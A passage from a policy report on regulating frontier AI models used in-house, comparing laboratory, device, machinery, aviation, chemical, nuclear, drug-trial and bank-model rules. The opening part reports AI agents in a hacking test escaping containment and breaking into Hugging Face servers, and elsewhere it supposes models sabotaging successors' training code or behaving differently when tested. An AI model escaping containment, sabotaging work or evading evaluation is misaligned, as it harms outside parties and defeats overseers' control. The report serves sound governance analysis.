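The work was testing by any ordinary definition, because the companies wanted to learn what the models could do. But it also produced something valuable in itself, which testing a toy or a car seldom does. A law that exempts all testing also exempts whatever the tests discover.

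The two companies chose to go to the government first, which a sale-based law would not have required. SB 53 might not have required it either, since no model had escaped, deceived anyone or caused injury. A less careful developer might have kept quiet or exploited the discovery.

Supporters of regulating at release can also cite this case. The companies say they test cryptographic ability before release partly because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". A rule that stopped developers from running powerful models internally could have delayed the warning, perhaps until an attacker found the same flaws.

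Outsiders can't yet judge how well the arrangement worked, including how prompt the reports were. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the companies have named no algorithm and won't publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Officials also described the discoveries differently. Three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate National Security Agency notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat".

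### How often such incidents happen

The Hugging Face case shows that a model can harm outsiders without a sale or release, but it provides little evidence of how common that is. KQED found that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models in development had gone wrong at companies that decided not to mention it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company's search found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. That is about one for every 120 million transcripts, but the rate is not a useful estimate of risk. One badly configured test can matter more than millions of uneventful conversations, and a model with no internet access has no chance to attack anyone, however many transcripts it produces.

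The known cases are also a skewed sample. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, outside researchers noticed the wiki, and Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records. A company that searches for incidents will look worse than one that doesn't. An incident inside a company may also leave no outside victim to report it. If a model inserted a flaw into its successor's training code, the kind of harm that most concerns Stix and colleagues, people outside the company might never find out.

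Hacking tests probably exaggerate the danger of ordinary use. For its tests, OpenAI removed safeguards, allowed far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and set hard tasks, some of them perhaps impossible. An employee who asks a model to tidy up some code creates none of those conditions. There is still no good public estimate of how often models doing real in-house work harm people outside the company.

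### Whether a different law would have prevented the break-in

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said it could have led to mandatory audits and measures to prevent such losses of control. They may be right, but the bill still might not have prevented the incident. It would have required an audit only once a year, and the break-in came about six weeks after the first signs.

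Casovan reports in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that Guidelight AI Standards suggested companies could have avoided the incident by following its standards. That suggestion has a similar problem. Guidelight has an interest in the conclusion, and nobody can test what would have happened in July 2026 if companies had followed the standards.

The dates allow a rough check on reporting rules. Suppose a law had required developers to report any escape from a test environment, whether or not it hurt anyone. If the deadline had been 15 days from the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, the day after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. A 72-hour deadline would have made it due on 30 June, eleven days before the agents ran that code. If the deadline had run from the sightings in late May, officials could have known about the escape around six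 weeks before.

Even the fastest reporting rule depends on someone at the company recognising what they have seen. The team that noticed the agents in May, the on-call staff in June and the security leaders in July each knew part of what had happened. An official who received a report on 30 June would also have needed the expertise to see its importance and the power to stop the tests. A deadline might still have helped by forcing these groups to share what they knew.

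Limits on in-house use would probably have done less to prevent the break-in. annawang's waiting period lets staff use a new model for safety testing from the first day, and SB 27 lets a developer evaluate a model during its delay, so OpenAI could have run ExploitGym under either. The break-in is therefore weak evidence for waiting periods, though it doesn't count against their other purposes. It is much better evidence for rules on how developers contain and monitor their tests, which is closer to what the fifteen attorneys general asked for.

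## How other product laws treat things made for one's own use

Product law can apply to products that are never sold. Hospitals devise their own blood tests, and factories build machines for their own use. Legislators have had to decide whether rules written for manufacturers should apply to these hospitals and factories, and their answers range from a full set of duties to a conditional exemption. Some of these answers would suit a company that builds an AI model and uses it only internally, but others depend on facts that don't hold for AI.

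### The FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses to examine specimens such as blood or tissue. The Congressional Research Service gives genomic tests for cancer and most newborn screening as examples. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, long maintained that it had authority over these tests but mostly chose not to use it.

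In May 2024, the FDA issued a rule to end that restraint. It added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products (Federal Register, 2025). Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) explains that most laboratories with their own tests would have faced review before use, quality-system rules and a duty to report adverse events. The FDA argued that a wrong result harms a patient just as much whether it comes from a commercial kit or the laboratory's own test.

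Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan of a federal district court in Texas struck down the rule. Papagiannopoulos's *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* describes the dispute as decades old.

Jordan began with the statute's definition of a device, which lists things such as instruments, machines and reagents. He read the list as covering physical products. In his view, a laboratory test is a professional service in which trained staff follow a procedure and report the results to a doctor. The staff use devices, but that doesn't make the whole procedure a device, just as using a scalpel doesn't make an operation a device. Jordan also pointed out that Congress had passed a separate law for laboratories in 1988. He didn't have to defer to the FDA's reading, because the Supreme Court had told judges in 2024 to interpret ambiguous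 statutes for themselves.

The rule therefore failed mainly because a service is not a device, rather than because there was no sale. Laboratories do charge for their tests. A frontier developer could similarly argue that using its own model to write code is an activity and not a product. That argument is weak against a law that names AI models directly, but stronger against a regulator that tries to extend a product law to in-house use by interpretation. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models come close to doing this, since they rely on a recital to cover some in-house use. However, EU courts tend to give a law's purpose more weight than Jordan did.

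The FDA did not appeal, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), and in September 2025 it deleted the ten words. It still regulates much of what laboratories buy, including test components, kits and some software. Arnold & Porter expect it to enforce even these powers narrowly. The AI equivalent would be to regulate the chips and computing services that developers buy. Officials could learn from purchase records that a company was able to train a large model, but not what its staff later did with it.

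### Certifying the laboratory instead of the test

The 1988 law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), applies to a laboratory once it tests human specimens for medical purposes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare health insurance programme, certifies the laboratory, not each test. The laboratory must have qualified staff and quality controls, and undergo regular inspections. Before it reports patients' results from a test it developed itself, it must establish how accurate the test is, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to use it.

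A laboratory's certificate covers tests it hasn't yet invented, so officials don't have to discover each test before they have authority over it. This would be an important advantage in regulating a frontier developer, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate AI companies as a whole also has it.

Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) after negligent laboratories harmed patients in the 1970s and 1980s. *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (Sundling, 2026) describes how missed diagnoses on Pap tests, which screen for cervical cancer, led to limits on staff workload. A technician may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours. A similar limit for the experts who review changes to an AI model's training process would make it harder for a company to have them approve changes after only a quick look.

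CLIA's main weakness is that it requires a test to measure something accurately but not to tell a doctor anything useful about the patient. An AI developer could similarly meet requirements for qualified staff and orderly records while using a model that was sabotaging its work. Inspections can also come late. Theranos, the blood-testing company, had been testing patients for about two years when inspectors found serious failings in late 2015, after a former employee complained.

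Laboratories reply that the system works. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) told CMS that certification, accreditation and staff licensing have produced safe and effective testing. It cited excellent results in its members' field on proficiency tests, in which many laboratories analyse standard samples and an outside body compares their answers. The association represents people who would bear the cost of stricter rules, but its evidence is still better than any regulator has about in-house AI. It would be hard to collect the same evidence on sabotage by a model, because a model, unlike a blood sample, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

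ADLM (2026), an association of laboratory professionals, wants AI tools in laboratories to stay subject to the same validation and monitoring as other tests. If CLIA is applied this way, a simple program that helps read slides would face closer checks before use than federal law requires for a frontier model that rewrites its developer's training code.

### A bill that starts duties at first use

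The *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in May 2026, would confirm that laboratory-developed tests are not medical devices and strengthen CLIA instead. Starting two years after enactment, a laboratory would need reasonable assurance that such a test was accurate and that its results served their stated medical purpose before performing it for patients. The laboratory would have to enter the test in a central database within 30 days of first using it on patients, or later if the database wasn't ready.

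The bill defines research use as work solely for developing tests or for science, "and not for use in making clinical decisions for individual patients", so research ends when somebody relies on the result. An AI law could similarly say that a model is no longer in research once staff put its code into the company's working systems. That is easier to establish than what the company intended the model for.

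Under the other definition, a test remains laboratory-developed if another laboratory with the same parent company performs it. AI legislators could use similar wording to make clear that in-house use includes use by subsidiaries, so that a developer couldn't change its duties by employing its engineers through, for example, a subsidiary in Ireland.

A third provision would be a poor one to copy for AI. Laboratories could ask an approved outside reviewer to confirm that a test met the standard. If the reviewer found that the test would probably cause serious harm, it would not tell the government as long as the laboratory stopped performing the test within ten days. That may be enough to protect the laboratory's future patients. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could switch off a dangerous model and officials would never learn what it had done, even if other companies were about to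 build similar ones.

The bill may not pass, and CMS may instead loosen the CLIA rules. The agency took public comments on the rules until 14 September 2026, and Sundling reports that a professional society expects a proposal for looser ones.

### The EU's conditional exemption

Under the older EU directives on diagnostic devices, a device that a hospital made and used itself did not count as put into service, so the legal duties did not apply. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, explains that the newer regulations treat such a device as put into service but lift most of the requirements if the hospital meets certain conditions. The EU AI Act's own-use wording also treats AI systems that companies build and use themselves as put into service.

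The order matters because a hospital that fails a condition loses the exemption and faces the full regulation. Hospitals therefore have a reason to keep evidence that they qualify, which they did not need under the old approach.

The conditions are in Article 5(5) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), which is not legally binding, explains them. A health institution must

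- make and use the device only within its own legal entity, and not on an industrial scale,
- meet the relevant safety and performance requirements for commercial devices,
- work under a suitable quality management system, in a laboratory that complies with the international standard for medical laboratories or with national rules,
- justify in writing why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs,
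- give the authorities information on request about how it makes, modifies and uses the device,
- publish a declaration that identifies the device and explains any safety requirement it doesn't fully meet,
- document the design, manufacture and performance of the highest-risk tests, and make sure that production follows those documents,
- review its experience with the device and correct any faults.

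Hospitals get this exemption because they fill gaps that manufacturers leave. In one of the group's examples, the commercial tests are for adults, but the hospital treats children, whose hormone levels can differ greatly. A manufacturer may see too little profit in such a test, and if hospitals had to meet the full regulation, patients might be left without one.

The exemption also covers software that a hospital writes for its own staff, even if they use it remotely, but not an app that patients use at home. So if a European hospital builds its own diagnostic program, it has to tell the public that the program exists. California's SB 53 doesn't require a developer to disclose that it has a much more powerful model in-house. Public declarations pose little risk to hospitals, since thieves and competitors have few reasons to want a hormone test. For AI, a confidential declaration to the regulator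 would be safer, and officials would still learn which systems to ask about.

Two of the conditions would work badly for a frontier developer. One is that the market offers no equivalent, which the developer could easily show because its best in-house model may well be ahead of anything on sale. When a hospital meets this condition, a patient gets a test that nobody sells, but an AI developer's lead over the market is one of the main reasons for concern.

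The limit on industrial scale has a similar flaw. Under the guidance, it depends on several factors, including how many devices the hospital makes, and analysing large numbers of specimens doesn't by itself break the limit. An AI developer makes a model once and can then run thousands of copies, so an AI law would have to measure how much a company runs a model rather than how many models it makes.

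The EU may soon loosen the exemption. Osborne Clarke's *EU device package envisages more support for 'orphan' and breakthrough products* (2026) reports that the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025) would drop the market comparison for in-house diagnostic tests. The proposal would also let hospitals transfer in-house devices to one another for public health or patient safety reasons, if they could trace each device and reported incidents back to the hospital that made it. The BioMed Alliance noted that Parliament and the Council were still discussing the proposal in mid-2026. The alliance welcomed the changes for in-house diagnostics but warned that other parts could lower safety standards.

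### Machines that a company builds for itself

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) has no such exemption for machines built for own use. It defines a manufacturer to include anyone who makes machinery "for his own use", and its duties also apply when a machine is first put into service. Before its workers switch on a metal press it built itself, a factory must therefore meet the same safety requirements and complete the same paperwork as a company that sells presses.

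The directive covers machines that employers build for their own use because it protects workers. A badly guarded press can crush an operator's hand whether the employer bought it or built it, and the operator has no more say in the design if it was built in-house. The directive also covers machines with no obvious manufacturer, by giving the manufacturer's duties to whoever first puts the machine into service.

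This is the most straightforward trigger for a frontier developer, because it needs neither a buyer nor an outside user. The directive also has a narrow exclusion for machinery that a company designs and builds specially for research, for temporary use in a laboratory. The limits on time and place are useful because an inspector can check them. An AI law could exempt a research model that ran for a fixed period in a sealed environment, without exempting one that regularly wrote production code.

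The duties themselves fit AI systems less well, because machinery rules mainly protect people within reach of the machine. A factory's workers can see a missing guard and complain to a labour inspector, but an engineer may not notice that a model has inserted a subtle flaw into training code, and a labour inspector would not know where to look. The directive also lets makers assess most machinery themselves.

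### Aircraft and the flight trigger

Under US aviation law, an amateur can build an aeroplane and keep it in a garage without an airworthiness certificate, but needs one before flying it. Older guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes these certificates as permitting "the operation" of amateur-built aircraft. Flight triggers the requirement because an aircraft can fall on strangers or hit another aircraft, whoever built it.

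The rules for amateur-built aircraft are lighter than those for commercial aircraft because the builder isn't selling anything and accepts much of the risk personally. To qualify, amateurs must have built the major portion of the aircraft solely for their own education or recreation. The EAA, an association for amateur builders, calls this the "51-percent rule". If a kit manufacturer has done 40 percent of the work, the owner can pay someone else to do less than 10 percent.

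The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft* lists the documents the builder must submit, including a construction log and a notarised statement of eligibility. The agency then sets operating limitations for each aircraft. Test flights normally begin in an assigned area away from crowds, and the pilot must show that the aircraft is controllable before flying it more widely. An AI law could similarly require a developer to run a model in a sealed environment first, and to give it internet access or permission to start training runs only after it had behaved well there.

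Hobbyists are a poor comparison for frontier developers, but the same regulation also covers companies. A planemaker needs permission to fly a design it is testing, even if it will never sell that design. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* lists research and development, tests to show compliance, and training the company's own crews among the purposes for which a company can get an experimental certificate. The Code's *Experimental airworthiness certificates* adds sales demonstrations.

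Aviation law thus requires permission for research, while AI laws tend to exempt it. A planemaker can fly a design that doesn't yet meet the normal standards, but only within limits set by the agency. A similar rule would suit AI researchers who need to build deceptive models or remove safeguards to study a danger. It would also cover the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which a law with a general exemption for testing would miss. Requiring permission would cause delays, since developers run far more experiments than planemakers do, so a permit for a class of experiments would be more practical than one for each run.

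### Applying these techniques to an AI model

In the earlier example, a developer finishes a model in January and starts using it in-house in February. The table shows roughly what would happen if legislators adapted each of these laws to AI.

| Law adapted | When the first duty would apply | What a change to the model would require |
|---|---|---|
| CLIA | Before staff rely on the model in February, when the company would need a certificate | The company checks the new version's performance itself |
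| Article 5(5) | At first use in February | The company evaluates and documents critical changes |
| Machinery directive | Before first use in February, when the full assessment would be due | A new assessment if the change in effect creates a new product |
| Experimental aircraft rules | Before the model first runs outside a sealed environment, possibly in January | A return to restricted testing after a major change |

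None of these duties would depend on release. Legislators could combine them, for example by requiring the few largest developers to be certified, as CLIA requires of laboratories, and to get a permit for their riskiest tests. Smaller companies could qualify for a conditional exemption like the one for European hospitals. But keeping a model in-house should not be enough to qualify, because the reasons for exempting hospitals don't apply to AI developers.

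### Differences between AI models and these products

These laws can rely on a check before first use because the products change slowly. A laboratory may use the same test for years, and a metal press changes little after the factory builds it. The maker usually has to decide only occasionally whether a change is large enough to need another check, while the developer in the example would have to decide every week.

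Outsiders can also see more of these products. Aircraft take off in public. A laboratory needs a CLIA certificate to be paid by Medicare, so hiding its testing means giving up that revenue. In-house use of an AI model produces no such signals.

The largest difference is how far the harm can spread. An AI model can harm people far from its developer, either directly, as in the Hugging Face break-in, or through a successor it helped to build. A faulty press or a crash injures people nearby. A faulty test harms the patients whose specimens the laboratory examined, and the laboratory can usually identify and retest them. Legislators can tolerate lighter checks on a hospital's own test partly because so few people depend on it. Rules on hazardous industrial processes deal more directly with harm that spreads beyond the site.

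This difference undermines the first condition of the European exemption, that the device must stay within one legal entity. The Medical Device Coordination Group allows a hospital to share the device's results with patients and other institutions, which is sensible when the result is a hormone level. But an AI model's output can be software or another AI model, and keeping the original model in-house doesn't contain the danger from that output. An AI exemption would therefore also need conditions on where the output goes.

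## How other sectors regulate internal processes

A leak from a chemical plant or a laboratory can harm people who have never bought anything from it. Such industries are often subject to process regulation, which governs how an organisation does dangerous work, whether or not it results in a product. Banks and trading firms also face rules on software they write only for their own use.

| Activity | What starts the duties | What the organisation must do first | Who checks |
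|---|---|---|---|
| Contained use of modified micro-organisms (EU) | Planning to use them at particular premises | Assess the risk and notify the authority, or get its consent for riskier work | National authorities |
| Hazardous chemical processes (US) | Having a threshold quantity on site | Analyse the hazards | The employer's auditors and government safety inspectors |
| Nuclear reactors (US) | Building or operating a reactor | Get a licence | Inspectors based at the plant |
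| Drug trials (US) | Planning to give people an unapproved drug | Apply, then wait 30 days | The FDA and an ethics board |
| Bank models (US) | Using a model in the bank's business | Validate the model (guidance, not law) | Bank examiners |
| Trading programs (US) | Having direct access to a market | Set automatic limits on orders | Securities regulators |

### Genetically modified organisms in the EU

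EU law on genetically modified organisms has a split much like the one between in-house use and release of AI systems. *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) covers work with modified micro-organisms, such as bacteria and viruses, behind physical or other barriers. A separate directive, 2001/18/EC, covers the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment without such barriers, in field trials or as products.

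Before starting contained work, a laboratory has to assess the risk. The assessment starts with the harmful properties of the original organism and of any genetic material the scientists insert, under the European Union's procedure. It ends by putting the work into one of four classes, which Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, summarises as negligible, low, moderate and high risk. The class determines both the barriers and the paperwork:

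- For class 1, the laboratory notifies the authority before first using the premises. Later class 1 work there needs only a written assessment.
- For class 2, it notifies the authority of each new use. It can start at once if the premises are already registered for work of that class or higher, and otherwise after 45 days unless the authority objects.
- For classes 3 and 4, it needs written consent, which can take up to 90 days.

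A laboratory that is unsure which class applies must use the stricter measures unless it has enough evidence to justify the lighter ones. It must tell the authority as soon as possible about any change that could significantly affect the risk. It must also immediately report any accident, defined as a significant unintended release that could be hazardous, even if nobody is hurt. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires loss of control of an AI model to be reported only after someone has died or been injured.

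Which of the two directives applies depends on whether the organism is contained, regardless of who holds it. A company that plants a modified crop in its own field has released it, even though it still owns the plants. A laboratory can pass a modified bacterium to another laboratory for contained use without placing it on the market. If AI law used the same test, an in-house model with internet access would count as released, but a model run by an outside evaluator in a sealed environment would not.

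This approach also requires laboratories, from class 2 upwards, to kill the modified organisms in their waste before it leaves. The nearest AI equivalent would be to inspect code written by an in-house model before putting it into a product or a successor model. That would be much harder, because no treatment removes hidden flaws from code as reliably as heat kills bacteria.

The evidence on how well the contained-use rules work comes mainly from the authorities that apply them. The European Commission collected questionnaires covering 2022 to 2024 from 27 member states and two other countries on notifications, inspections, waste and accidents. The Commission's earlier report, on 2009 to 2014, found that most work was in classes 1 and 2, with work in the higher classes much rarer but increasing. Most of the work was research. These reports show that governments can keep track of work that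 never leads to a sale. They can't show how many accidents the rules prevented, because Europe has no comparable group of unregulated laboratories. The directive also doesn't cover modified plants and animals.

Containment sometimes fails even at licensed sites. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The virus was not genetically modified, so a different licensing system applied, but that system also relied on containment and inspection. The government department that inspected the site was also a major customer of the laboratory there. A later review recommended moving the inspections to an independent safety regulator.

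The United States has an even earlier trigger for some pathogens. IAPS's *AI-Relevant Regulatory Precedents* points to a case study of the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories to register before they possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins. A possession trigger would suit model weights, since a thief can steal a finished model before anyone has used it. But registration doesn't guarantee careful handling, as an incident in 2014 showed. A laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the programme, may have exposed about 75 of its own staff to live anthrax after failing to sterilise samples properly.

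### Chemical plants and management of change

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace-safety agency, has had a standard for process safety management since 1992. It covers any process that involves at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. With a few exceptions, the standard applies whether the company sells the substance, uses it up or only stores it.

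An employer above the threshold has four duties that bear on AI:

1. A team analyses what could go wrong, what would happen and which safeguards would stop it. It repeats the analysis at least every five years.
2. The employer reviews changes to the process before making them, a procedure called management of change.
3. Within 48 hours of an incident that caused or could have caused a catastrophic release, the employer starts an investigation.
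4. At least every three years, the employer audits its own compliance.

The third duty covers near misses, which most AI incident rules leave out. It also requires a written report that identifies the causes and goes to the workers whose jobs it affects. If OpenAI had sent a report on the agents' first escape in May 2026 to everyone running hacking tests, it might have helped the staff who investigated the June alert recognise what they were seeing. Reports alone may not be enough, though. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) notes that incident reporting in healthcare works best when combined with standard corrective actions.

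Engineers often cite the Flixborough disaster to explain the need for management of change. In 1974, staff at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor and joined the reactors on either side of it with a temporary pipe. Nobody did proper engineering calculations for the pipe. It failed two months later, causing an explosion that killed 28 people.

Under the US standard, an employer needs a written procedure for every change except a like-for-like replacement. The procedure must cover the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The employer must train workers in the change before restarting the process.

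Now take the developer in the earlier example, whose engineers alter an in-house model every week. In the second week of March, they want to switch to a version with extra training on the company's code and let it start small training runs. Under an adapted rule, they would first have to

- explain why they need the new version and the new permission,
- test whether the new version is more likely to insert flaws or conceal what it does,
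- tell the people who review its work what to look for,
- state whether the permission is permanent or ends on a particular date,
- get approval from a named person with the authority to refuse.

Copying the same weights to another server would count as a like-for-like replacement, but installing new weights never would. The developer therefore couldn't avoid a review by calling each week's change too small to matter, though it could make some reviews shorter. The rule would also cover the new permission, which annawang's system of hashes would miss.

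By the end of June, the company would have done about twenty of these reviews, and staff might start copying the previous week's form. Chemical plants reduce the number of reviews by setting safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. Operators can make adjustments within those limits without a review. A developer could decide that a new version needs only a short review if its permissions stay the same and its scores on sabotage tests stay below a fixed limit. Chemists can calculate the temperature at which a reaction runs out of control, but nobody yet knows what score on a sabotage test is low enough.

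An AI developer would also need to redo the full hazard analysis every few months, rather than every five years, which may be reasonable for a refinery. Each weekly review covers one change, while the full analysis covers how all the changes work together.

### Evidence from factory inspections and accidents

Some of the best evidence on workplace inspections comes from an experiment by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, published in *Science* in 2012. They compared 409 workplaces in high-hazard industries that California's safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Because the selection was random, the inspected workplaces are unlikely to have been safer to begin with. But the study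 measured ordinary injuries, which are common enough to measure in a sample of this size. Explosions are so rare that a similar experiment on them would need far more workplaces, and so would an experiment on AI models sabotaging their successors.

The Seveso III directive is Europe's main law on major chemical accidents. Agence Europe's *Fewer major industrial accidents thanks to EU’s ‘Seveso III’ directive* describes a report in which the European Commission found the directive effective, with room for improvement. The Commission drew on information from member states for 2015 to 2018 and an analysis of its database of major accidents. A fall in accidents is encouraging, but plant closures or better equipment could also explain part of it.

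The US record includes two kinds of failure, one of which is poor coverage. In 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents, examined 167 serious incidents involving reactive chemicals that had occurred over about two decades. More than half involved chemicals that the federal process-safety rules didn't cover. Some substances are fairly harmless alone but explode when mixed or heated, so a list of individual chemicals misses them. A computing threshold for AI models could similarly miss a danger that comes from a combination, such as a modest model with permission to start training runs.

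The other failure is poor compliance. The rules did cover BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion in 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Those killed were in or near trailers that BP had placed close to a hazardous unit. According to the Chemical Safety Board, contractors had moved into the trailers before BP finished its management-of-change review. OSHA had visited the refinery after earlier accidents but had not done a thorough process-safety inspection, which might have revealed such problems. An AI developer could also have an excellent written procedure for changing its models but let engineers skip it when they were in a hurry.

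### Nuclear plants and resident inspectors

Nuclear regulation relies much less on the operator's own checks. In the United States, nobody may build or operate a civilian reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Universities need licences even for small research reactors that produce nothing for sale, although the rules for research reactors are different.

The NRC also bases resident inspectors at each power plant, normally at least two. They can enter the control room, read maintenance records and attend meetings, and the plant is not allowed to warn staff that an inspector is coming. Kwon and Casper contrast this access, which includes live monitoring data, with the limited information AI regulators receive. The NRC normally moves inspectors to another plant after seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. Legislators could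 apply a similar limit to the embedded evaluators in California's AB 1, probably with a shorter period because AI companies change faster.

Nuclear law also has a more detailed rule on changes than chemical law. A plant operator can alter equipment or procedures without the NRC's permission unless the change meets one of eight criteria. These include a more than minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident and the possibility of a new type of accident. The operator first judges whether the change meets any of the criteria, but it has to record its reasons, and an inspector can read them and disagree.

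This would be a good way to decide which changes to an AI model are material. For example, a developer could fix bugs without asking, but would need permission before letting a model start training runs for the first time, because that creates a new way for things to go wrong. Of twenty changes in five months, the regulator would have to approve only the one or two that gave the model new powers, and its inspector could check that the developer hadn't mislabelled the rest.

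Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick. The corrosion had developed over several years while inspectors were on site. The US Government Accountability Office later concluded that the inspectors had seen signs of the leak without recognising what the signs meant. The NRC had also allowed the plant to postpone the shutdown that revealed the damage.

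No US power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979. Effective inspection may be one reason, but plants also improved their designs and training after that accident, and there are too few reactors to separate the causes. Davis-Besse is clearer evidence for a narrower point, that access is of limited use unless inspectors understand what they see.

### Drug trials before any sale

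Thalidomide strongly influenced the rules on drug trials in the United States. In the early 1960s, while the FDA was still considering whether to approve the drug, the company that wanted to sell it gave tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called research. About 20,000 patients took them, and at least 17 children were born with defects. The FDA had kept the drug off the market but had little control over what the company did before approval.

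Congress tightened the law in 1962. A company that wants to give an unapproved drug to people must now send the FDA an investigational new drug application, with results from animal studies, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold". An ethics board must also approve the trial. The company must report unexpected serious reactions within 15 days, or 7 if they are fatal or life-threatening. It must also file an amendment before making most significant changes to the plan.

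These duties begin when the work first puts people at risk. A company can invent a molecule and test it on cells without an application, which protects early research. An equivalent AI rule would let developers train and study models in sealed environments without applying, but would require an application before a model acts on real systems. The June 2026 executive order on AI also uses a 30-day period, but that period comes before release to partners, not before in-house use.

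Early drug trials appear fairly safe under this kind of regulation. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues examined 394 early trials at three Pfizer research sites, in which 11,028 participants received a drug, and counted 34 serious adverse events and no deaths (*BMJ*, 2015). The trials excluded cancer drugs, and the study had no unregulated trials for comparison. Smaller companies with less experience than Pfizer may also do worse.

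In 2006, six healthy men in a London drug trial became seriously ill within hours of receiving an experimental antibody called TGN1412. Several had organ failure, though all six survived. British regulators had approved the trial, but animal tests had not adequately predicted the danger. Staff had dosed the men one after another, too quickly for any reaction to appear in between, and regulators afterwards advised researchers to treat one volunteer first and wait. AI developers could take the same precaution by starting with one copy of a new model on limited work, since a test may fail to predict how hundreds of copies will behave together.

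### Models that banks build for themselves

Banks write software to estimate losses, price investments and decide whom to lend to. They seldom sell it, but an error can cost them billions. The most influential guidance on managing this risk is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7. It comes from the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

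The 2011 guidance treated models a bank built itself the same way as models it bought. The bank was supposed to validate each model before first use, generally with people who had not developed it and had no stake in the result. These reviewers needed enough authority to get the model changed, which the guidance called "effective challenge". If they found significant faults, the bank was to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until it fixed them. The bank was also to validate material changes, log every change to the code and review each model at least once a year.

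Validating AI systems before their first use would add a standard that systems must meet, which annawang's waiting period lacks. Independent validators inside the company would also be easier to introduce than outside inspectors, but their weakness is that the company employs them.

Validation failed at JPMorgan Chase before most of its "London Whale" losses of 2012. In January of that year, nine months after regulators issued this guidance, the bank adopted a new in-house model of how much one of its trading portfolios might lose in a day. Its reviewers approved the model even though staff had to copy figures between spreadsheets to run it. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The new model roughly halved the reported risk and brought the traders back within a limit they had been exceeding. The portfolio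 eventually lost about $6 billion. The trades themselves caused the loss, but the error that validation missed had made them look safer.

Regulators replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still says validation generally happens before first use, and it keeps effective challenge. But it drops the annual review and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also says supervisors won't criticize banks merely for failing to follow it, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

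The replacement also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of such systems. So the best-developed rules for in-house models don't cover the kind of model that frontier developers build. Regulators apparently decided that principles for statistical models didn't transfer easily to these systems, which is some evidence against simply extending SR 11-7 to AI developers.

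Bank supervisors have begun asking about generative AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's June report, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cite six people who described growing efforts to contain the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have usable tools even without new rules. Because supervisors oversee the whole bank, they don't need a separate trigger for each new technology. The entity-based proposals for AI share this feature.

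In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of AI, which the government now calls super intelligence. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying each system by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can move money may therefore be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. These criteria are a better guide to in-house risk than training compute, but applying them requires knowing what each system is allowed to do. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. Its effect will therefore depend on the examiners.

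### Knight Capital and trading programs

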